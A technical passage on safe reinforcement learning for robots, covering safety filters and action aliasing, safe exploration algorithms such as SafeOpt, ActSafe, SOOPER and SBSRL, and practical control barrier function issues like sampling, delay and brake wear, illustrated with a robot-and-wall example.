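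Suppose the highest-valued action is to accelerate straight ahead, but if the robot must brake, it would do best to swerve around the wall too. Projection changes the forward component to −1.5 and leaves the sideways component at zero, so the robot brakes while heading straight toward the wall. Braking and swerving would also be safe, and more valuable, but projection doesn't select that action because it is further from the original proposal.

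The remedy is to search only among the safe actions:

choose u to maximise Q(x, u), subject to u being safe in state x.

The algorithm must apply the same restriction when it estimates the value of the next state. Otherwise the estimate may be based on a future action that the filter would never allow. The restriction also keeps unsafe actions out of the search. The robot has no data on these actions, so its estimates of Q for them may be meaningless.

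Krasowski and colleagues report the finding differently, saying it shows that Q-learning needs no change when the algorithm records proposed actions. The two statements seem compatible. In that case, the algorithm's values already include the effect of the filter, and projecting the best proposal loses nothing. Gros and colleagues, by contrast, analyse values that are accurate only for safe actions.

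Policy-gradient methods need a different correction. They adjust the policy's parameters θ by estimating how a small change in θ affects the return. For a policy that always outputs the same action in a given state, the projected action changes by

(change in the proposed action) × M,

where M is a matrix that depends on the limits the action has reached. If those limits are flat, M keeps movement along them and removes movement across them. In the example with forward and sideways acceleration, M multiplies the forward part by 0 and the sideways part by 1. An algorithm that leaves out M credits the policy for forward changes that never reach the motors.

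Policies that choose actions at random pose another problem, because projection concentrates probability on the edge of the safe set and the resulting distribution usually has no formula. Gros and colleagues proved that the algorithm can still estimate the gradient without bias by evaluating the executed action and using the probability of the proposed action to compute the change to the policy.

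These corrections remove bias but not action aliasing. When the policy proposes 1, a slightly different proposal produces the same motion, so the correct gradient in that direction is zero.

### In the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to combine projection with learning. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, and the critic learns the value of proposed actions. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the critic learns the value of executed actions. In this case, the algorithm has to differentiate through the projection, using the matrix M.

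In principle, the choice does not affect the best achievable result, since Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two descriptions have the same optimal values. Both contain the same steps and only group them differently. The state leads to a proposed action, the proposed action to an executed action, and the executed action to the next state and reward.

For some algorithms, even the training is identical in both arrangements. A2C, for example, chooses actions at random and learns the value of states but not of individual actions, so it makes the same updates in both if it starts from the same parameters.

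The difference appears with algorithms such as TD3, which train a deterministic policy by following the critic's gradient. When the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic is flat across unsafe proposals, but the errors in any real critic can create gradients that help the policy escape. If the filter is instead part of the policy, M removes part of the gradient regardless of the critic's accuracy. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that action aliasing does more damage when the filter is in the policy.

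They tested three remedies:

- **A penalty in the reward**, for a filter in the environment. It equals w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, where w is a weight that the engineer chooses.
- **A penalty in the policy's training loss**, for a filter in the policy. It uses the same distance, but considers only the current step.
- **A penalty critic**, also for a filter in the policy. This extra network predicts the total of all future penalties.

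The squared distance between a proposal of 1 and an executed action of −1.5 is 6.25, and it shrinks as the proposal approaches the safe range, which restores a slope. A constant penalty separates safe proposals from unsafe ones but is the same for 1 and −1. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often outperformed constant ones, and Bejarano and colleagues later confirmed this in quadrotor hardware experiments.

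The penalty in the training loss is zero once the proposed action is safe, so by itself it can move the policy only to the edge of the safe set. The penalty critic can move the policy further inside, because actions at the edge may lead to more interventions later.

The tests covered a pendulum, a planar quadrotor, a point robot that had to drive around obstacles to a goal, and a household energy system with a battery and a heat pump. The table gives TD3's average returns over seven training runs, each evaluated with ten seeds. Higher (less negative) returns are better. The rows with a penalty use the best of four penalty weights for each task, which somewhat inflates their returns.

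| Method | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Energy system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| … with penalty in the reward | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Filter in policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| … with penalty in the training loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| … with penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Placing the filter in the policy without a remedy was clearly worse than placing it in the environment on every task except the pendulum, because several training runs failed to converge. Adding a remedy made it match or beat a penalised filter placed in the environment. However, differentiating through the projection made training take about 3.5 to 12.5 times as long.

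These results qualify the 2023 advice to add a penalty. On the energy system, every penalty weight lowered TD3's return. On the pendulum, a weight of 2 eliminated interventions but cut the return from −11.5 to −45.5. With A2C on the navigation task, the same weight cut the return from −19.5 to −56.1 and raised interventions from 57 to 100 per episode. In that task, an obstacle always stood between the robot and its goal, so the best route ran close to the unsafe region.

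Penalties can still make a large difference. A2C's return on the pendulum rose from −177 to −25 with a penalty weight of 0.5, but only to −156 with a weight of 2. An engineer should probably try several weights, including zero, and judge the results by task performance as well as the number of interventions. Markgraf and colleagues regard treating the unmodified filter as part of the environment as a strong default, especially when the penalty is hard to tune.

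An engineer can also reduce interventions without changing the reward. In RL-CBF, Cheng and colleagues added a neural network that learns the filter's usual correction and applies it to the action before the filter runs. The corrected action is often already safe, in which case the program does not have to solve the projection problem. The filter still checks the corrected action, so the guarantee is unchanged.

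### Gradients through a simulator

The algorithms described so far estimate from samples how a change in the action affects the reward. A differentiable simulator can calculate this directly by working backwards from the reward, through the equations of motion, to the action. Walter and colleagues built what they describe as the first effective provably safe filters for learning with differentiable simulators.

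By the chain rule, the effect of a proposal on the reward is

(effect of the executed action on the reward) × (effect of the proposal on the executed action).

In the wall example, projection makes the second factor zero for an unsafe proposal, so no learning signal gets through. Walter and colleagues prove that, for the kind of safe set they use, projecting an unsafe action always removes at least one direction from the gradient. If the action is a single number, this removes the whole gradient. In their pendulum task, which has such an action, 2 of 10 training runs with projection never converged.

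One remedy is again to add the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the training loss. The other is a ray mask, which moves every action toward the centre of the safe range in proportion to its distance from the centre. In the wall example, the centre is −1.75, and the highest possible action, 2, maps to −1.5. A proposal of 1 becomes about −1.57. The gradient stays nonzero but shrinks to a fifteenth of its size, because the mask compresses 3.75 m/s² of proposals into 0.25 m/s² of safe actions. Like the rescaling described earlier, the mask also changes safe proposals, so −1.5 becomes about −1.73.

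A hyperbolic version of the mask leaves safe actions nearly unchanged and moves unsafe ones close to the edge. Its gradient is never zero, but for a proposal of 1 it is about a billionth of its original size. This may explain why the hyperbolic mask produced much worse policies on the balancing tasks than Walter and colleagues had expected. After they added the distance penalty, the mask achieved the best quadrotor performance and converged in all ten runs on every task.

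Walter and colleagues compared SHAC, an algorithm that uses simulator gradients, with SAC and PPO. On the quadrotor, SHAC's return fell from −157 without a filter to −333 with plain projection and −251 with the plain ray mask. Adding the distance penalty to projection restored the return to about the unfiltered level. PPO's return improved from −1,710 to −402 with plain projection, probably because the filter guided its exploration toward states that also earned a high reward.

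No filter was best in every case. On the energy task, the ray mask improved SHAC's return from about −114,000 to −8,800 but lowered PPO's from about −2,700 to −339,000. On the pendulum, SAC did well without a filter and diverged with either filter, whereas Krasowski and colleagues had found almost no difference between filtered and unfiltered SAC on their pendulum. A filter's effect on learning seems to depend on details of the set-up that none of these studies isolates.

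Filtering also slowed training. On the pendulum, training took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long with projection as without a filter, and 7.5 to 9.9 times as long with the ray mask.

### When the best safe policy remains available

A safety filter does not have to lower the best return a robot can safely achieve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if the filter is permissive enough, the best policy trained and run behind it performs as well in the long run as the best safe policy.

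Every policy behind a correct filter is safe, so none can achieve a higher return than the best safe policy. If the filter never changes a safe action, it leaves the best safe policy unchanged. The best return achievable with the filter therefore equals the best return of any safe policy.

To guarantee safety, the filter must never accept an unsafe action. To allow optimal performance, it must also leave unchanged every action of at least one optimal safe policy. A filter can meet the first requirement but not the second, and training cannot correct this.

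Suppose the robot starts 2 m from the wall and has to reach it and stop there in the shortest possible time. If it can brake at 2 m/s², it can accelerate to 2 m/s and complete the trip in 2 seconds. A filter that assumes it can brake at only 1 m/s² makes it start braking at about 1.63 m/s, and the trip takes 2.45 seconds. However long the robot trains, the best policy behind this filter takes 22% longer than the best safe policy.

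The filter must also behave consistently, because the argument assumes that the filtered robot is a Markov decision process. A shield that stores a fallback manoeuvre may respond differently in the same physical state, depending on which manoeuvre it has stored. Including the stored manoeuvre in the state restores the Markov property. A filter that updates its model during training is harder to accommodate, because the learning problem changes with each update.

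Even a perfect filter guarantees only that the best safe policy is available, not that training will find it. Markgraf and colleagues note that algorithms rarely find optimal policies when states and actions are continuous, and action aliasing can make the search harder.

### Removing the filter after training

A policy trained behind a filter may learn to avoid unsafe actions by itself, and could then run without the filter. CBF-RL combines filtering during training with a reward that favours safe actions, and reports that a humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter at run time. S-3PO, from the Carnegie Mellon group, penalises the policy with an "imaginary" cost for violations that the safety monitor prevents, so that the policy learns to avoid them.

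A policy trained behind a filter does not automatically learn to propose safe actions. If interventions are not penalized, action aliasing means that training does little to discourage unsafe proposals. In tests by Markgraf and colleagues, a quadrotor policy trained with TD3 still triggered the filter about 194 times per episode after training.

A penalty can change this behavior. On the energy system, TD3 policies trained with a penalty weight of 1 or 2 triggered no interventions in the final tests. But even if a policy completes ten test episodes without an intervention, the true share of episodes with an intervention could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

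The safety proof does not cover the policy without the filter, because it depends on the filter checking every action. Without the filter, a new disturbance or an unfamiliar starting position may lead the policy to take an action that the filter would have blocked. The policy may also not have learned to recover from the resulting state, since the filter kept the robot away from such states during training.

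An engineer who wants a guarantee for the policy without the filter needs separate evidence about that policy. A neural network verifier can sometimes prove safety for a limited number of steps, and the episode tests of Kushwaha and Biron can bound the probability of a violation under the tested conditions. If the policy rarely triggers the filter, removing the filter saves little besides computing time.

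## Exploring outward from a known safe policy

A safety filter is only as reliable as its model, which may be trustworthy for only part of a task. For example, a robot may have plenty of data on slow driving and none on fast driving. To collect the missing data, it has to drive faster, but the model can't yet be used to show that this is safe. Progressive methods move outward in steps, each short enough for the existing data to cover.

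The steps form a loop:

1. The algorithm holds a certified region of states, controller settings or policies.
2. Inside that region, it picks the action whose outcome it can predict least well.
3. The robot takes the action, and the measurement tightens the error bounds.
4. The algorithm adds everything that the tighter bounds certify and starts again.

The loop needs a starting region and a limit on how quickly safety can change with speed, such as a Lipschitz constant. The limit makes it possible to extend the result of one trial to nearby speeds.

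### How one measurement certifies the next

Suppose a robot approaches a wall at a constant speed and starts to brake at a line on the floor. Its safety margin is the distance left to the wall when it stops. An engineer does not know how well the brakes work on this floor, but assumes that the margin changes by at most 1 m for each 1 m/s change in speed.

A first trial at 0.5 m/s gives a margin of 0.6 ± 0.05 m. The true margin at that speed is at least 0.55 m, so it cannot reach zero until the robot drives 0.55 m/s faster. This certifies speeds up to 1.05 m/s.

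The next trial should be near the top of that range, where the margin is less certain. After the first trial, the margin at 0.6 m/s must be between 0.45 and 0.75 m, but the margin at 1 m/s could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.15 m. The robot tries 1 m/s and measures a margin of 0.3 ± 0.05 m. The true margin there is at least 0.25 m, which extends the certified range only to 1.25 m/s. The steps get shorter as the robot approaches the limit, and they stop when the measured margin is no larger than the measurement error.

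If the assumed rate of change is too low, the robot can crash. At 0.5 m per 1 m/s, the first trial would certify speeds up to 1.6 m/s. But both measurements fit a robot that starts braking 0.7 m from the wall and slows at 1.25 m/s², and at 1.6 m/s that robot would hit the wall at 0.9 m/s. The second trial would not have exposed the mistake, because the wrong rate permits the margin to fall by up to 0.25 m between the trials, and the actual fall, allowing for measurement error, was between 0.2 and 0.4 m.

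Even the original rate holds for this robot only up to 1.25 m/s, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Assuming too high a rate is safe but slows exploration. With an assumed rate of 2 m per 1 m/s, the first trial would certify speeds only up to 0.775 m/s.

### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, uses this loop to tune settings such as controller gains. A Gaussian process gives upper and lower bounds on how well each setting works, and a setting counts as safe if its lower bound is above a threshold. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might certify new settings as safe, SafeOpt tries the one with the widest bounds. It includes settings that might certify others because an algorithm that only looked for high scores might never test the edge of the safe region, even if the best setting lay beyond it.

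The theorem guarantees that, with a chosen high probability, every setting the robot tries is safe. It assumes that the first setting is safe and that the Gaussian process bounds are valid. The second assumption is harder to meet, as Fiedler and colleagues showed when they observed unsafe trials with a conventional scaling factor.

In 2016, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used SafeOpt to tune a controller on a physical quadrotor. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) notes that a policy tuned this way suits only one task, and that someone has to reset the system between trials. According to *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), such methods are also restricted to policies with few parameters, such as PID controllers, because they have to maintain an explicit safe set.

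The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of settings. If each setting ranges from 0 to 1 and one trial certifies everything within 0.25 of it in every setting, two trials cover a single setting, but ten settings need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, trials, and twenty need about a million. Even a small neural network has over a thousand parameters to set.

SafeOpt can also miss safe settings surrounded by unsafe ones. A legged robot might be stable at a slow walk and at a fast trot but fall at the speeds in between. Starting from the walk, SafeOpt stops at the first unstable speed and never finds the trot. Baumann and colleagues designed GoSafe, a 2021 extension, to search for such regions by testing settings outside the certified region. If the robot gets too close to a limit during a test, GoSafe switches back to a known safe controller, which must be able to recover safely from that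 point.

### Keeping a way back

A harmless state can still trap the robot. Suppose a delivery robot exploring a warehouse finds a ramp that it can drive down but not up. The floor at the bottom is safe, but without information about the other exits, the robot has no certified action left once it gets there.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) and Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) dealt with this problem for Markov decision processes with finitely many states. Their algorithms explore in such a way that the robot never gets stuck without a safe action. In the 2016 approach, a new state has to pass three tests:

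- The state itself is safe, according to the lower bound of a Gaussian process.
- The robot can reach it through certified states.
- The robot can return from it to the known region through certified states.

The ramp fails the third test until the robot has certified another way out. It might be able to do this if the floor near the exit resembles floor it has already measured. As with SafeOpt, the guarantee holds with high probability if the Gaussian process bounds are valid.

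Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that these methods need an accurate probabilistic model of the system. They suit a rover whose movements are predictable but which must learn which slopes are too steep, and are much less useful for a robot whose braking behavior is unknown. Scaling them to problems with many state variables is also computationally hard.

### A Lyapunov function and a pendulum

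Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the loop to continuous states and neural network policies. They treat a robot as safe if it can always return to a goal state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. The certificate is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If the policy lowers the function's value at every step from every state where that value is at most some constant c, the robot stays in that set of states, called a region of attraction, and eventually settles at the goal.

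The model is uncertain, so the algorithm uses an upper bound on the next Lyapunov value. It cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid. Each grid point inside the region must satisfy

upper bound on the next value < current value − Kτ,

where τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. The number K combines limits on how fast the Lyapunov function, the dynamics and the policy can change. If all three limits are 1, K is 3, so with τ = 0.01 the value must fall by more than 0.03 at each grid point.

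The robot can explore with any action that is certain to leave it inside the region, even one that does not lower the Lyapunov value, because the certified policy can bring it back from there. Among these actions, the algorithm picks the one with the most uncertain outcome, adds the measurement to its data, and looks for a policy with a larger region.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated region always lies inside the true one and no exploratory action takes the robot out of it. After finitely many measurements, the algorithm has also certified at least as much as an ideal explorer that knows the effect of each action on the Lyapunov value to within ε. The proof assumes:

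- deterministic dynamics with known limits on their rate of change;
- a model error that fits the kernel, with a known bound on its norm;
- a suitable Lyapunov function and a first policy that works near the goal;
- a robot that can reach any state in the region that the algorithm wants to measure.

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues list this method as one of only three that guarantee state-wise safety during training without a separate filter.

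The experiment used a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The initial model used too low a mass and left out friction, so the first policy worked only in a small region. After 50 measurements, a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons worked in a much larger region and balanced the pendulum far better. The estimated region lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell.

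The program departed from the theory. It optimised the policy approximately, which gave up the exploration guarantee, and fixed the scaling factor of the Gaussian process bounds at 2, so the intended probability applied to each state separately rather than to the whole region at once. The pendulum has only two state variables, and Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that the grid grows too quickly for larger systems.

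An earlier study, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), estimated the region of attraction for a pendulum with a fixed controller. Without such measurements, a model with the wrong mass and friction gave a region that included unsafe states. The learning algorithm started within 5 degrees of upright and gave a conservative estimate.

### ActSafe: certifying policies

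ActSafe certifies whole policies and does not need a grid of states. It keeps a set of plausible models of the robot and certifies a policy as safe if its expected cost under the worst of them is within the budget. In the theoretical version, the algorithm can also use a certified policy to certify similar ones. If the budget is 0.01 and a policy's worst-case cost is 0.006, the algorithm can add any policy whose actions differ so little that they could add at most 0.004 to the cost.

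At first, the algorithm ignores the task and picks the safe policy that leads the robot through the states and actions where the model is least certain. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising the reward.

ActSafe, by As and colleagues, must start with at least one policy whose expected cost is within the budget. The paper suggests getting this policy from a simulator or demonstrations. It also assumes Gaussian noise, known reward and cost functions, limits on how fast the dynamics and cost can change, and dynamics with a bounded norm in the kernel's function space. It proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. After enough episodes, the policy is also within ε of the best one that a given number of enlargements can reach.

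This guarantee, like the zero-violation theorems for finite problems, bounds only the expected cost, so single episodes can still exceed the budget. The number of episodes in the theorem is also very large for long tasks. Doubling the episode length multiplies that number by at least 64, and halving ε multiplies it by at least 4.

In their first tests, As and colleagues ran ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. It explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety penalty, while a version that used only the average model was unsafe. ActSafe's final reward was somewhat lower because it explored cautiously.

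For control from camera images, the models were an ensemble of several neural networks trained on the same task, and their disagreement was used to measure uncertainty. Untrained networks cannot certify anything, so every method first collected data for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. This was less than 5% of the total data, but on a physical robot making 60 decisions per second it would mean almost an hour of unprotected driving, which an engineer would need to supervise closely or replace with simulation.

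After this warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than the other methods on Safety Gym tasks, although one of those methods earned slightly more reward. On three harder tasks that gave a reward only at the goal, ActSafe did far better than a version of it that pursued reward from the start, and it violated the constraint only once. These results support deliberately exploring the edge of the safe set.

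### Starting from a cautious policy

During its first stage, ActSafe may do the task arbitrarily badly. SOOPER, the algorithm that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present, learns the task and enlarges the safe region together. It starts with a cautious policy, called the prior policy, from a simulator or recorded data. A new policy controls the robot for as long as the prior policy could still take over within the budget. At each step, the algorithm adds

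cost so far + cautious estimate of the future cost if the prior policy takes over after this action.

If the sum is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over.

Take again the budget of 3 seconds per episode close to the wall, and suppose the robot has already spent 1.2. If the future cost after the proposed action is at most 1.5 seconds, the total is 2.7 and the new policy continues. A little later, the robot has spent 1.3 seconds and the estimate has risen to 1.8. The total would be 3.1, so the prior policy drives from there. (The actual algorithm discounts later costs.)

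The new policy trains mostly in the learned model, where an episode ends whenever the prior policy would take over. The final reward is then a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would have earned, so the new policy learns to avoid handovers when it can do better by itself. A bonus for uncertain states and actions encourages exploration.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes when the dynamics are simple enough for the model to learn quickly. ActSafe's theorem bounds only the final policy's loss.

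The assumptions about the dynamics are much the same as ActSafe's, but the requirement on the prior policy is stronger. With high probability, its expected future cost in *every* state must be no higher than the best safe policy's. The new policy can lead the robot into states the prior policy would never have visited, where a policy trained in a simulator may have had little practice.

The proof also adds a penalty for model uncertainty to the estimated cost, and this penalty can be much larger than the cost itself. With a discount factor of 0.99, seven state variables, noise of 0.1, a scaling factor of 2 and a maximum cost of 1, the formula multiplies the uncertainty by about 7,200. An error of 0.001 in the predicted state would add about 7 to the cost of each step, and the robot would hardly ever leave the prior policy. The practical program makes the penalty a tunable parameter and replaces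 the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks.

SOOPER stayed within the cost budget on five simulated tasks in which the robot's dynamics differed from those the prior policy had trained on. Wendl and colleagues estimated the costs from batches of 128 runs, with five random seeds. In another test, the robot had to reach a smaller goal than the one used to train the prior policy. Starting from that policy, SOOPER learned faster than a method that used hand-written braking as its backup. Versions that learned the task from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

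Wendl and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 decisions per second. The prior policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward while keeping the average cost within the budget. SOOPER also safely improved on a prior policy trained from 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving.

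These results are impressive for learning on hardware, but the constraint mainly limited the car's kinetic energy when it hit a tyre, so a run could include light contact and still satisfy it. This kind of limit is more suitable for a small car among tyres than for a robot among people.

### Testing a policy in several sampled models

Finding the worst plausible model is usually intractable, and the practical versions of ActSafe and SOOPER approximate it. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw a finite number of models at random and require the policy to meet a slightly tighter budget in all of them.

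Suppose the robot starts braking 0.7 m from the wall, and three sampled models brake at 1, 1.25 and 1.6 m/s². The weakest brakes limit the robot to about 1.18 m/s. If the real robot brakes at only 0.9 m/s², it needs 0.78 m to stop from that speed and hits the wall. The method therefore needs enough samples for at least one to be close to the real robot, and the tightened budget covers the remaining difference.

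To start, the algorithm, SBSRL, needs a model with a known error bound and at least one policy that is safe, by some margin, for every model within that bound. It then maximises the reward under the average model, but each episode must also visit sufficiently uncertain states and actions. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does this, the algorithm adds no extra exploration. Exploration ends when no safe policy meets this requirement.

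Vignola and colleagues prove that the expected cost is within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The proof relies on two conditions, each of which may fail with probability δ: the Gaussian process bounds are valid, and one sample is close enough to the truth. They also prove that exploration ends after finitely many episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those connected to the starting set by a continuous path of safe policies. The guarantee is limited to these policies because the method may never find a separate safe region.

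The required number of samples is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))),

where n is the number of state variables, B bounds the norm of the model error, and φ grows as the samples have to match the robot more closely. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, two state variables need about 66,000 samples, and seven need about 5 × 10¹⁵. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their Gaussian process experiments and 5 networks on hardware. They describe the formula as a worst-case bound and found that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

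With 30 samples, SBSRL kept a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole within their budgets throughout training across five random seeds, and reached nearly optimal rewards. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the budgets on both tasks. But the main experiments drew new random errors at every time step instead of sampling whole models. This is faster, but the theorem does not cover it. One of two alternatives that did sample whole models had small violations on the cart-pole.

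The hardware test again used the race car. The input included past measurements and commands to account for delays, which brought it to 45 numbers, too many for a Gaussian process to handle easily. Vignola and colleagues collected 25,000 steps with a safe but mediocre policy, trained the networks on them, and let the car learn for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The reward improved while the average cost stayed within the budget, which deliberately allowed minor contact with the tyres. A version that used only the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs.

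Vignola and colleagues state that the neural network version is a heuristic that the theorems do not cover. The hardware results are therefore evidence that cautious use of several models works on this car, but they do not show that the car met the conditions of a proof.

### When the robot changes

All of these theorems assume that the robot's dynamics stay the same. In the theoretical versions of the algorithms, new measurements can rule out models but never bring one back, so the certified region does not shrink. If the brakes wear, however, the algorithm may already have ruled out the model that has become correct.

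In the wall example, two trials certified speeds up to 1.25 m/s. If the braking deceleration then drops from 1.25 to 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.78 m to stop from that speed but has only 0.7 m, so it hits the wall at 0.4 m/s while still inside its certified region.

One remedy is to lower the bound as a measurement ages, just as it is lowered for speeds further from the one tested. Suppose the margin at any speed falls by at most 0.01 m per day. Ten days after the trial at 1 m/s, its lower bound has dropped from 0.25 to 0.15 m, which certifies speeds only up to 1.15 m/s. A new trial can restore the range if the brakes are still good. This handles gradual wear but not sudden changes, such as oil on the floor or a new payload. Sudden changes require a check during operation, like the one that kept Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor away from the fan.

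### When the safety rule grows instead

The methods above keep the safety limit fixed while the robot's knowledge grows. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a policy on a series of tasks with increasingly complex safety rules, much as parents let a child take on riskier activities over time.

The example is a grid world based on the game Minecraft. The first rule forbids contact with lava or with a monster called a creeper. A later rule allows contact with lava after the agent has collected wood and visited a workbench, where it could build a bridge. Another rule allows contact with the creeper after the agent has collected wood and iron and visited a smithing table, where it could make a sword.

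Whether an action is safe now depends on what happened earlier. Omi and colleagues track earlier events with a finite-state machine, a small program that moves between a fixed number of conditions, such as "no wood yet" and "has wood". They add the machine's current condition to the agent's state. If an event breaks the rule, the machine can never return to an acceptable condition, and the agent receives a penalty. Such a rule could forbid the robot from going within half a metre of the wall until it has tested its brakes.

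The method needs no model of the dynamics. An engineer writes the rules by hand, and the agent must be able to recognise events such as "touching lava", at least with some probability. The agent carries what it learns about safety from one task to the next, so it should break fewer rules on each new task.

However, the safeguard penalizes a violation after it happens and does not block the action that causes it. The formal specification makes the rule precise and ties the reward to it, but does not prove that the next action is safe, so Omi and colleagues report "near-minimal" violations rather than zero. They tested the method in the grid world, in a video game and in fine-tuning a language model, where violations during training do not injure anyone. On a physical robot, the same state machine could supply a safety filter with the rule that currently applies, but the filter would still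 need a certificate for each rule.

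## Running the guarantee on a real robot

The proof for the wall problem assumes that the robot measures its distance exactly, reacts instantly and brakes at 2 m/s². A physical robot updates its commands at intervals, reacts late and wears out. Engineers often learn that an assumption has failed from the robot's logs, where different failures produce different patterns.

### Control in discrete steps

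A continuous-time barrier condition has to hold at every instant, but a computer checks it only when it calculates a new command. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), who studied barrier-function filters that run in discrete steps, point out that the check certifies the action for that moment, not for the interval until the next check.

Suppose α is 10 per second and the robot is 1.4 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s. Its spare distance is 0.4 m, so the barrier condition allows full acceleration. If the robot holds that command for 0.1 seconds, it will be 1.19 m from the wall, moving at 2.2 m/s, and will need 1.21 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it will hit the wall at about 0.3 m/s.

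The barrier function also doesn't restrict the robot's actions when it is standing still, because the spare distance changes at the rate −v − vu/2, which is zero for every action when v = 0. The condition therefore lets a robot that has stopped at the wall accelerate into it. With continuous control, the filter would correct this as soon as the robot moved, but with 0.1-second steps the robot would try to move 1 cm into the wall before the next check.

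Blind spots like this are common. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024) shows that they always exist when a single smooth function describes a bounded safe set and the action affects the motion in the same way in every state. The usual sign in the logs is chattering, in which the command switches rapidly between the policy's action and a strong correction.

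The problem also occurred on a physical quadrotor whose filter ran 60 times a second. The quadrotor oscillated and left the safe set when the filter used one barrier function, but stayed inside when it used two whose blind spots did not overlap.

Engineers can also shrink the safe set to allow for motion between checks. In a simple simulation, the theorem required almost no shrinking at 10,000 checks per second. At 100 checks per second, it required so much that the filter's optimisation had no solution. The filter still worked at 100 checks per second without shrinking, but the evidence for its safety then came from testing. The theorem probably requires much more shrinking than necessary, but few robots can run a filter 10,000 times a second.

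*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) instead adds a margin to the barrier condition and looks for the smallest one that covers the change between checks. In the wall example, a robot moving at 2 m/s can lose at most 0.42 m of spare distance in one step, so if it has more than that, it can safely take any action until the next check.

### Delay

A command also takes time to reach the motors. Suppose the brakes respond 0.1 seconds late and the robot keeps accelerating at 2 m/s² in the meantime. If it starts at 2 m/s, it covers 0.21 m during the delay and reaches 2.2 m/s, then needs another 1.21 m to stop. The total is 1.42 m, compared with 1 m without the delay. In the logs, the measured acceleration looks like a delayed copy of the commanded acceleration, and the robot keeps speeding up after the filter has commanded full braking.

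The robot can use the commands it has already sent to predict its state when the next command will take effect. It can then check that state instead of assuming the worst case every time. Suppose it is 1.5 m from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s. If it has just commanded full acceleration, it will be 1.29 m away at 2.2 m/s when the next command takes effect, with 0.08 m to spare. If it has just commanded full braking, it will be 1.31 m away at 1.8 m/s, with 0.5 m to spare.

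Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) simulated this method in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* for a car that approaches a slower one and whose commands take effect after 1.2 seconds. A filter that ignored the delay broke both the distance limit and the braking limit, because it reacted late and then commanded too much braking. With prediction, the car stayed within both limits. When the filter assumed a delay of only 0.6 seconds, the car broke the distance limit again, until the researchers added a margin that grows near the edge of the safe set.

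Their theorem requires a bound on the effect of prediction errors. If the margin is too small for that bound, the theorem guarantees only that the car stays within a somewhat larger set. The commands already on their way when the filter starts must also be safe, because the filter cannot recall them.

### Worn brakes and wrong measurements

If the brakes also deliver only 1.6 m/s², the stopping distance from 2 m/s rises to about 1.72 m. A robot that allows for the delay but not the wear starts braking 1.42 m from the wall and hits it at about 1 m/s. Weak braking is easy to see in the logs because the measured deceleration stays below the commanded one. The gap grows over weeks if the brakes are wearing, but appears suddenly on a wet floor.

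Measurement errors are harder to find because the logs contain the robot's own estimates. Suppose the robot may be 5 cm closer to the wall and 0.1 m/s faster than it estimates. With the delay and the worn brakes, it must start braking at an estimated distance of 1.92 m, nearly twice the original 1 m. It could also touch the wall while its logs show 5 cm of clearance. An independent measurement, for example from external cameras, would reveal the error.

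The 1.92 m is an example of a robust margin, which covers several errors at once by assuming the worst combination. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2023) builds such margins into the barrier condition. The condition covers bounded disturbances, bounded measurement errors and commands that stay constant between checks. With it, a model of a wheeled robot avoided obstacles without violating its safety constraints.

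### Missed obstacles

A filter can only protect the robot from obstacles it has data on. If the sensors miss a glass door, the logs may show a normal run with plenty of spare distance until impact. If the sensors detect an obstacle late, the spare distance drops suddenly at detection and may already be negative.

Larger braking margins do not help with an obstacle that the sensors never detect. They can help with late detection if the engineer also limits the robot's speed to what its sensors can support.

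### Time-outs and outdated plans

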